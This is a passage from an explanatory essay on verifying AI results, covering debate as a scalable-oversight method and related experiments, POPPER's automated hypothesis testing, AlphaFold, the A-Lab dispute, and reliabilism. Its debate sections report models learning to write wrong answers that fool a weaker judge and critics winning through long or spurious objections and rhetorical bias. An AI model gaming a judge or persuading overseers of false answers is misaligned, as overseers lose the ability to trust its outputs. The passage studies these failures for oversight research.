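For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of her ten statements is false, but not which one. He picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten again, and they continue for about 300 rounds. Bob reaches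 the factor only if he guesses right every time, which has a probability of one in 10³⁰⁰. Alice can't find the factor either, but she can make her argument without knowing it.

In this case the judge could run the quick test herself and ignore the debate. For a long argument about economics or medicine, there may be no such test, and the judge would see Bob object to one statement after another that turned out to be true.

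*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposed one remedy, which is to make the first debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of work, but the argument may become enormous. For the computer program, the debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

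Prover-estimator debate avoids this problem. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to estimate how probable each one is. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to judge directly. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was, and she loses the same amount if she named the wrong direction.

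This spoils Alice's trick with the ranges. Bob says that exactly one of the ten statements is false and that each of them is therefore 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice can't tell them apart either, so she picks one at random and says that 90 per cent is too low. With probability 0.9 the statement is true, and she gains 0.1. With probability 0.1 it is false, and she loses 0.9. On average she gets

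*0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.*

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits what she can gain by lying and takes a manageable amount of extra computation.

Some honest arguments can lose, because Bob can cast doubt on a correct argument by giving many of its parts slightly low probabilities. Alice is sure of winning only if her conclusion is not too sensitive to any of them, a condition Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the argument that it works is stable, because the majority stays the same even if a sixth of all the studies turn out to be worthless. A long mathematical proof is not stable, because one false line can ruin it. For such arguments, their theorem gives no method that takes less work than checking everything.

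The theorem was wrong in the first version, from June 2025. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities, and the proof failed. The July 2026 version has a corrected definition and three additional authors, who found and fixed the mistake.

### Experiments with human judges

Whether debate helps real judges has to be tested. In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few of the image's pixels. When it saw six pixels, having two agents compete to convince it raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This was encouraging, but sentences can be ambiguous or misleading in ways that pixels can't.

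Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tested debate on questions in ordinary language, with mixed results. They often compared it with "consultancy", in which one system argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question the system. Debate did better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in one experiment with human judges, many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. When judges could see everything, debate was not consistently better than letting them answer on their own. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages.

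Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 people and several AI models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life", hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules. About half the participants started with a false belief about the subject in general. Every participant chose a statement, read one exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

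| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people who read a debate is statistically significant, and so are the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma. Participants who were very confident after a debate were also right more often. But people who had read a debate still chose the false statement in more than two cases out of five, compared with one in two for random guessing. The debate and consultancy groups also started from different points and had only about 92 and 80 participants, so the gap between their final scores, 57.6% against 48.8%, could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct some false beliefs, but weaker evidence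 that it works better than consultancy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, deliberately gave one side a rhetorical advantage, whereas Carro and colleagues gave both debaters the same rules. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then made one side's speeches longer, filled them with jargon, added fallacies or exploited people's tendency to stick with the first thing they hear. They did not allow the debaters to invent evidence. Each of 369 people read one debate and could earn a bonus by naming the culprit.

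On average, the changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that had them, whether that side was right or wrong. The estimate is uncertain (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2 points), and no single technique had a significant effect by itself. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one AI judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so an average debater's jargon may have a smaller effect. But training a system to win debates would select in much the same way for whatever persuades the judge.

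### Experiments with weaker machines as judges

Many developers would rather have an AI model judge the debates, because people are slow and expensive. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic.

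The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, cutting the judge's false-pass rate by between 7 and 10 percentage points while the judge rejected correct answers about as often as before. In one of these pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the puzzles itself, against 62.5 per cent for the model it was judging. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Further rounds of argument did not help in any pair. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that a critic no better than the judge would not help.

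These judges faced debaters that had not been trained to convince them. Such training makes the test harder, because a model rewarded for convincing a judge will find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model from Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as the judge. They withheld the correct answers from training and used them to measure how far the judge's opinion departed from the truth.

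Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to play a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start. The model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the true answers. This two-point gain is small, but with the critic, accuracy also did not collapse after its peak. That matters more, because a developer who lacked the true answers would not know when to stop the training.

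But Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early runs, its objections grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem because longer objections swayed the judge. A 150-word limit prevented this but sometimes kept the critic from explaining itself properly. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think this kind of exploitation is probably the normal outcome unless developers take steps to prevent it.

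### Where the analogy breaks

Freivalds's test has a known upper limit on its false-pass rate, which holds for every possible wrong answer. An experiment on debate measures only how often its judges were wrong, with the questions and debaters it used. No theorem shows whether a better debater would make the judge more or less accurate.

The theorems about debate don't fill this gap, because they assume the judge's final decision is correct. In prover-estimator debate, the person in the last round is an "oracle" whose answer to each small question is correct by definition, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants could be wrong. If jargon can sway a judge on a small question, a debater can steer the argument towards questions where it will.

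Repetition also helps less when the judge is a person. Each round of Freivalds's test halves the false-pass rate because the coin tosses are new. But someone misled by jargon in a debate will probably be misled again if they judge the same debate again, and different people may share the same misconception.

Debate comes closest to a proof system when the critic produces something that the judge can check without trusting either side. In Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, the critic often produced an input on which the proposed program gave the wrong result. Such an input refutes "this program is correct" just as a black swan refutes "all swans are white", however eloquent the critic is. The judges in the detective debates had no such check because they had never seen the original stories. When the two sides disagreed about what a clue meant, the judges could only decide whom to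 believe.

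## Can machines carry out the tests of empirical hypotheses?

A judge can confirm that a program is incorrect by running it on an input that makes it fail. Testing whether a gene helps to cause a disease is harder, because someone has to collect data with instruments that work and then decide whether the data bear on the claim. A proof kernel can do neither, because it only checks whether one statement follows from others.

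Judging whether data bear on a claim is the hardest part of a test to delegate to a machine. A prediction always depends on auxiliary hypotheses, so a machine can record its data perfectly, do the statistics correctly and still test something other than the claim.

### POPPER

Language models can produce hypotheses much faster than people can test them. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of several language-model agents that automates the testing.

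One of their examples is the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. POPPER starts from the denial of this, which statisticians call the null hypothesis: ZAP70 does *not* regulate interleukin-2. It then repeats four steps:

1. A design agent proposes a consequence of the null hypothesis that data could contradict. For example, ZAP70's activity in different tissues should be unrelated to the activity of the interleukin-2 genes. The agent sees the names of the available tables and columns but none of the data.
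2. Another language model, the relevance checker, rates how strongly the consequence follows from the null hypothesis. If the rating is too low, the design agent has to propose something else.
3. An execution agent writes and runs code to test the consequence. It reports a p-value, the probability of getting data at least this extreme if the consequence were true.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product is high enough, it rejects the null hypothesis and reports the original hypothesis as validated. Otherwise it returns to step 1, until it has used up its allowance of tests.

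The version that Huang and colleagues tested analyses existing databases, but they say that the same procedure could direct laboratory experiments.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

P-values alone are poorly suited to an agent that decides after each test whether to run another. If the null hypothesis is true and the agent stops as soon as one p-value falls below 0.05, it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on the first test, but a 23 per cent chance within five independent tests.

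An e-value behaves like the return on a bet. A gambler stakes one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that give him back at most a dollar on average if the null hypothesis is true. The e-value is the amount he actually gets back, and he can stake all of it on the next test. If three independent tests return 4, 2.5 and 3 times his stake, he ends up with

*4 × 2.5 × 3 = 30 dollars.*

If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. If it were higher, gamblers who stopped at 20 dollars would get back more than a dollar on average. A researcher who accepts a 5 per cent error rate can therefore reject the null hypothesis at 20 dollars, and 30 is more than enough. In general, the threshold for an error rate α is 1/α. The gambler may stop whenever he likes and choose each bet based on earlier results, as long as the odds on each new bet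 are still no better than fair.

POPPER's conversion formula, with the setting that fits the ZAP70 example, is

*e = 1 / (2√p).*

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. In the ZAP70 run, the first test looked for physical contact between proteins and gave a p-value of 1, which reduced the total to 0.5. The second compared tissues and gave 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth, on rare mutations, gave 0.00047 and brought the total to 30.78. These figures are consistent only if the missing result also halved the total. Huang and colleagues generally accepted a 10 per cent error rate, which makes the threshold 10, so the hypothesis passed.

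### How often POPPER was wrong

Huang and colleagues shuffled each column of their data at random, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and counted any hypothesis that passed on the shuffled data as a false alarm. LIGO's analysts did much the same when they shifted one detector's recording in time against another's.

| | Six mixed fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
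| POPPER: false hypotheses passed | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER: true hypotheses passed | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| No relevance checker: false hypotheses passed | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Older way of combining p-values: false hypotheses passed | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

POPPER stayed close to its 10 per cent limit or below it, and the relevance checker was essential to that. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, but with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, 78 per cent of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses passed.

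Huang and colleagues also gave the interleukin-2 task to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who had doctorates or were working towards them. POPPER's error rate and its success with true hypotheses did not differ significantly from theirs, but with only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. POPPER worked 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

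An error rate of 10 per cent is also less reassuring when a machine supplies the hypotheses, because most of them may be false. If only one in ten is true, and POPPER passes 60 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones, three in five of the hypotheses it passes will be false. A stricter threshold would pass fewer false hypotheses but would also miss more true ones.

### Is rejecting a null hypothesis falsification?

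POPPER is named after Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to derive risky predictions from a hypothesis and give it up if the predictions failed. The system instead tries to refute the denial of the hypothesis that a scientist gives it. If it cannot refute the denial, it reports the hypothesis as "unvalidated", which does not mean false, so a biologist with a false hypothesis would never learn from POPPER that it was false.

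A small p-value does not strictly contradict the null hypothesis either. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row. Popper knew that no finite run of results contradicts a statement about probabilities, and thought scientists needed a rule for treating very improbable results as ruled out. POPPER's threshold of one chance in ten is such a rule, though a lax one.

It still makes sense to call the procedure a test of the original hypothesis if a false hypothesis would probably not pass. Huang and colleagues prove that at most 10 per cent of false hypotheses will pass, on three assumptions:

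- Every consequence that POPPER tests really follows from the null hypothesis.
- The agents choose each test without information about the data it will use, and their training was independent of the data.
- The decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

Programmers can enforce the third assumption. The first is a judgement about biology, and the ZAP70 example shows how it can fail. ZAP70 is active mainly in T cells, the white blood cells that also make most of the body's interleukin-2. A tissue sample with many T cells will tend to show high activity in both, whether or not one regulates the other. So "ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2" does not imply that their activity is unrelated, and the second test should not have counted. Without it, the total would have been about 5.8, below the threshold. Biologists have other good evidence that ZAP70 affects interleukin-2, but the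 same test could help almost any gene that is active mainly in T cells pass the threshold.

Shuffled data cannot expose this mistake, because shuffling removes the correlation that causes it. The relevance checker is supposed to catch it, but the checker is lenient. Three of the authors rated 90 proposed tests and judged 77 per cent to be strongly implied by the hypothesis, while the checker rated 85 per cent that way. In a separate analysis of failures, 17 per cent of them came from tests that did not follow from the hypothesis, and 36 per cent from the system misinterpreting p-values.

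The second assumption is doubtful because the biological databases are public, and language models have probably been trained on papers that analyse them. If one of those papers reported that a certain gene stood out in a database, a model may propose the test that will find it again, without looking at the data. If the original finding was a fluke, POPPER would count the same fluke as new evidence. Shuffled data don't reveal this problem either, since nobody has published papers about them.

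### AlphaFold's blind test

Testing a system on unpublished answers removes the second problem. Every two years, laboratories that have just worked out a protein's structure, but not yet released it, let others try to predict it. According to the organisers' account, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

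In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, in CASP14, a blind test of protein structure prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold could not have copied the structures from its training data because they had not yet been published, and independent assessors scored its predictions.

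AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, which people can test in the same way. Jumper and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains whose structures were newer than the training data. On average the two nearly matched, with a score of 90 corresponding to an accuracy of about 89. The correlation was 0.76, so the accuracy of an individual prediction can still differ considerably from its score.

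Crystallographers have since found another way to check AlphaFold's predictions. An X-ray experiment on a crystal records how strong the scattered rays are but not how their waves line up, and one way to recover the missing information is to start from a model of the protein. This usually works only if the model is within about 1.5 ångströms of the true structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that Terwilliger and colleagues tried AlphaFold's predictions as starting models for 215 structures that researchers had solved by other means, probably because no existing model was good enough. The predictions worked for 208 of them.

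Despite these successes, an individual prediction is not a measurement. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares predictions directly with experimental data and reports that some differed even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high. AlphaFold also does not account for molecules that bind to the protein and can change its shape. The paper recommends treating the predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment. The blind test supports a claim about how often AlphaFold is right, but each new predicted structure is a separate claim.

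### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had no known answers to check its results against. It tried to make crystalline materials that computer calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. Each crystal structure produces peaks at characteristic angles, which software used to identify the product. If less than half of the powder was the intended material, the system tried another recipe.

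Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues announced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (November 2023) that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected to the analysis. He told Chemistry World (2024) that the automated fitting was at "completely novice human level". He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then went through the X-ray data for each compound and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

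The most common mistake was overlooking disorder. In the calculations, each kind of atom has its own fixed places in the crystal, but in many real crystals two similar metals share the same places at random. A predicted "ordered" material can therefore look new when chemists already know the disordered version.

For Mg₃NiO₄, for example, the calculation predicted that magnesium and nickel would occupy separate places. That arrangement would produce an extra peak near 21 degrees in the X-ray pattern, but the measured pattern has none. The atoms' spacing is also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide's to nickel oxide's. A random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel, which chemists have studied for years, would have that spacing.

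In other cases the ordered and disordered versions of a compound would give nearly the same X-ray pattern. One claimed compound contained tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons and so scatter X-rays almost equally. Leeman and colleagues thought it was probably a known relative of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab had classed as full successes:

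- 18 had a very poor fit between the model and the data.
- 8 had a fit that used a different structure from the one predicted.
- 24 had no evidence of the predicted order, although a disordered version was already known.
- 3 were correctly identified but not new.

Leeman and colleagues had to trace the X-ray data from published plots and don't claim that their fits are definitive, but their criticism of the method is convincing. The A-Lab looked for evidence that the target was present. A claim to have made a new material also requires ruling out every known material that might have formed instead. Popper asked for this kind of attempt at refutation, and a confidence score for the target can't replace it.

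Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In 2026 Szymanski and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They had removed one compound because it was in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 successes, or 63 per cent of the targets, and called the other four inconclusive. These 36 are not the same 36 samples that Leeman and colleagues assessed. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now ends in "inorganic materials".

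The correction does not fully settle the dispute, because the two sides count successes differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. This is reasonable for testing whether the robots can make what the calculations propose, but chemists often already knew the disordered version. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) finds previously reported disordered relatives for 22 of 35 A-Lab successes. A program found the same relative as Leeman and colleagues in 16 of those cases, so machines can now do part of the comparison that the A-Lab left out.

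New materials do turn up, though less often than the first announcement suggested. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) reports attempts to make 34 predicted materials. Three formed the predicted ordered structure and had not been reported before, and a fourth had a new structure but a known composition. People still check the machines' identifications. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), researchers inspected every X-ray pattern again by hand after the experiments. In *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a specialist checked the automated fits against alternative materials.

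*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, credits the A-Lab with automated synthesis guided by X-ray data but accepts the correction's limits on which materials the lab identified and which were new. This assessment seems fair. People could place more trust in such a laboratory's identifications if chemists slipped in powders of known composition, including disordered ones, and counted how often the software misidentified them.

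### Agents that ignore their own results

The A-Lab's software followed a fixed procedure. Newer agents, built on language models, choose what to measure next and interpret the results, so it matters whether they revise a hypothesis when a result contradicts it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, examined this in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify the ions in a simulated solution using a limited amount of sample. In another, it had to infer the layout of an electrical circuit.

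They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in the records of the runs, for example as stating a hypothesis, gathering evidence or revising a belief. The labels showed how often certain patterns occurred:

| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers evidence and then ignores it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
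| It never revises a belief | 71% |
| It revises a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Some of this is harmless, because an agent that only has to run a standard simulation may have no belief to revise. The agents ignored evidence most often on routine tasks of that kind, in 82 per cent of records. But on the tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses, they still ignored evidence in 60 per cent of records and left hypotheses untested in 63 per cent.

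The agents were also inconsistent. On the ion task and a task about identifying molecules, the chance that an agent would succeed four to six times in a row was below 5 per cent. Ríos-García and colleagues then gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. This helped on some routine tasks, but on the harder ones the agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

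These percentages need some caution because one of the models under test did the labelling. Developers have also released much stronger models since, so the figures may not describe current agents. And a written record may leave out reasoning that affected what the agent did.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that how such agents produce a result cannot justify it. This is a serious objection if the agent's own testing is the only evidence. Popper's view implies that it matters much less if someone else can test the result, since he thought a theory's standing did not depend on how somebody came up with it. A careless agent can propose a good drug, and a proper trial will show that it works, but the same agent should not run and interpret the trial unsupervised.

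### Did the model really discover it?

A claim that an AI system made a discovery is also a claim about where the result came from. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that such claims about origin fail Popper's test of falsifiability. A language model may have reasoned its way to a result, or it may have repeated something from its training data in different words, perhaps translated from another language. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies keep the training data private. They also usually can't see how much the scientists' prompts helped or how many attempts failed before one succeeded. By the time someone tries to repeat the experiment, the company may have changed the model.

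Mossel therefore asks for four things to be public whenever people credit an AI system with a discovery: the code that trained the model, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and answers. He notes that IBM has released the first three for its Granite models, and that researchers can already control for the fourth by running their own experiments.

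Claims such as "This proof was not in the training data" are falsifiable in Popper's strict sense, so Mossel is wrong to call them irrefutable in that sense. One document in the data containing the proof would refute the claim, just as one black swan would refute "all swans are white", and the company could search for that document. The claims have trouble meeting Popper's other requirement, that different people be able to carry out the test. A discovery that only the model's owner can examine is like what Popper called an "occult effect".

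Outsiders can also refute some claims of novelty without access to the training data. Palgrave and his colleagues did so for the A-Lab by looking up known materials in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard reference for chemists. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* describes another case, in which a generative AI model proposed a compound whose disordered form chemists had first made in 1971. An earlier publication is enough to show that a result isn't new, but if nobody finds one, the model may still have learned the result from a source they missed.

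None of this affects whether the result is true. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid if Claude had found every step in a forgotten journal. Mossel's demands matter for deciding who deserves credit and for predicting whether the model can solve the next unsolved problem.

### Empirical arguments in Lean

Even if a proof assistant's kernel cannot test an empirical claim, it can check the reasoning that leads from data to a conclusion. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, propose a procedure in which an AI agent writes down a model of the problem and all the assumptions it needs, a scientist approves or rejects them, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows.

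They tried this on four small problems: predicting the colour of the next ball from a box, estimating the number of fish in a lake, deciding when to salt water so that it boils soonest, and working out how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. Two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked on each problem separately. Both reached correct answers with accepted proofs every time. The proofs had between 115 and 428 lines, and the scientist had to read between 16 and 97 of them, or about one line in eight over all eight runs.

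The lines that remain for the scientist are the ones that can be false about the world. In the first problem, a box holds 50 balls, and the first ten drawn are all black. In similar boxes, 75 per cent of the balls are black on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The probability that the next ball is black depends on an assumption that the problem does not supply, namely how the boxes vary around that average:

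- If they vary smoothly, according to a standard formula called the beta-binomial distribution, the answer is about 82 per cent.
- Suppose instead that 84 boxes in 100 contain 37 or 38 black balls, equally often, while 8 contain only black balls and 8 contain 25. The average and standard deviation are practically the same, but ten black balls in a row now make it likely that this is one of the all-black boxes, and the answer is about 91 per cent.

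Lean would accept a correct proof of either answer from the assumption behind that answer. To choose between the answers, someone has to find out how the boxes were filled.

This makes translation riskier than it is in mathematics. To trust the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check that Lean's statement of the theorem meant the right thing, and the proof added nothing to Lean's standard axioms. An empirical proof adds every measurement and every assumption about the instruments as premises. Lean's kernel will accept a mistyped number or a wrong unit as easily as a true premise. Medvedev and colleagues recognise this and say scientists will need to know their subject well and be fluent in a formal language.

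Writing out the premises is still useful because it gives critics specific claims to dispute. A formal version of the A-Lab's argument for a new material might have three premises: the measured X-ray pattern matches the target's, no known material would produce the same pattern, and the instrument was working. Lean would confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but a chemist would ask who had checked the second one.

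## When is it reasonable to trust a process that nobody can inspect?

A chemist who can't check a premise herself may still accept it from a method that is usually right about such things. In 1979 Goldman proposed reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a good espresso machine. Unlike a lucky cup from a bad machine, a good cup from a reliable one makes another good cup likely, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

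### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, applied this idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. Under their definition, a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Nobody has to follow every step of the simulation, which Humphreys had argued was impossible.

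Durán and Formanek ask for more than Goldman did, though. On Goldman's view, someone who learns a fact from an algebra textbook is justified as long as algebra is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek think that a scientist should also be able to give reasons for considering a simulation reliable, and that these reasons should come from reliable methods. For example, a simulation of Schelling's segregation model starts by placing households at random, so if the random number generator is faulty, the results may be worthless even though the rest of the program is correct. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reliable methods ends. In practice it often ends with something people can check themselves, such as a small case worked out by hand.

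They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests whether the equations describe the world, usually by comparing results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Scientists build several models with different structures and see whether they all give the same result. Changing the settings of one model is not enough.
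- **A history of successes and failures.** Programmers tend to keep methods that have worked and drop those that have not.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this weak on its own, because one expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and adds two kinds of evidence to technical performance: whether a system draws on established science, and whether its results survive debate among scientists. His main example shows why performance is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos. About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. Given one new photo from each group, the network gave the convicted or wanted person the higher score for criminality about 95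 times in 100. Durán describes this as classifying 95 per cent of the faces correctly, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained the network again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had not simply memorised the photos.

Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing the network when it labels a man a criminal. The network uses nothing that people know about crime, and who counts as a criminal depends on laws, policing and courts. He is right. The test with random labels shows only that the two sets of photos differ in some way, not that criminals have different faces. The difference could come from how the photos were chosen or which people the courts convict.

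Debate can also reveal limits that a technical test misses. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immune systems. The first team largely accepted the warning and continued its research. The debate narrowed the group of patients for whom doctors should consider the drug, though it did not establish whether the drug worked.

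### Which cases does the success rate cover?

A success rate applies to a class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Durán says a reliable system gives true results over "an appropriate range of cases", but the hard part is deciding which range is appropriate. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

Suppose a proof checker passes 20 of 1,000 false proofs in a test, a false-pass rate of 2 per cent. It passes 2 of the 900 proofs with crude errors (about 0.2 per cent) and 18 of the 100 with subtle errors (18 per cent). All three rates are correct, but 18 per cent is the relevant one if the next proof comes from someone who never makes crude errors.

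The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. With only 100 subtle errors in the test, the true rate for such errors could easily be from 12 to 27 per cent.

Durán concludes from the case of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán reports that Watson did well in the United States, although some of the claims made for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched what local doctors thought best. The local doctors may sometimes have been wrong, so this does not measure Watson's errors exactly.

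Acting on a process's result can also make its track record inapplicable. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted how dangerous pneumonia would be for a patient. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was accurate for past patients because hospitals had treated them more intensively. If a doctor relied on that prediction to send a patient with asthma home, the patient would miss the care that had made the prediction accurate.

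### Reliable for whom, and reliable enough for what?

The person who uses a system also affects whether its results lead to true beliefs. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of KIARA, a project to build robots that explore dangerous places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. When the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced police officer may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer knows that the software can be wrong even when it gives that score. The robot also maps radiation, but the map is designed for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could enter a contaminated room believing it is safe.

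Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. The same is true of proof checkers. Lean correctly accepted the code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, but a reader could still have mistakenly concluded that it had checked the written paper.

They also argue that the success rate a system needs depends on what is at stake. They use a well-known example in which a man sees a long queue at his bank on a Friday and decides to come back on Saturday, because he remembers the bank is open then. If missing the deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open, but if missing it would be disastrous, they would say he doesn't know until he has checked.

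Philosophers disagree about whether the stakes affect what somebody knows. A simpler explanation is that the probability stays the same but the man needs a higher one before he acts. If acting on a false claim does 99 times as much harm as failing to act on a true one, it makes sense to act only when the claim is more than 99 per cent likely to be true. This explains the examples just as well, and it lets people with different stakes agree on how strong the evidence is.

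Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. A certifier would need a "construction model" from the developers that lists the main components, the design choices and the problems the developers expect. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some knowledge of how a system works, though much less than someone would need to follow every step.

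### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

A person who has checked a system's answers to a thousand easy questions may want to rely on it for a question that nobody can check. Goldman's eclipse example helps only with claims that people will eventually be able to check. For claims that nobody will ever be able to check, the system's track record has to come from other claims, which people can often check because they are shorter or simpler.

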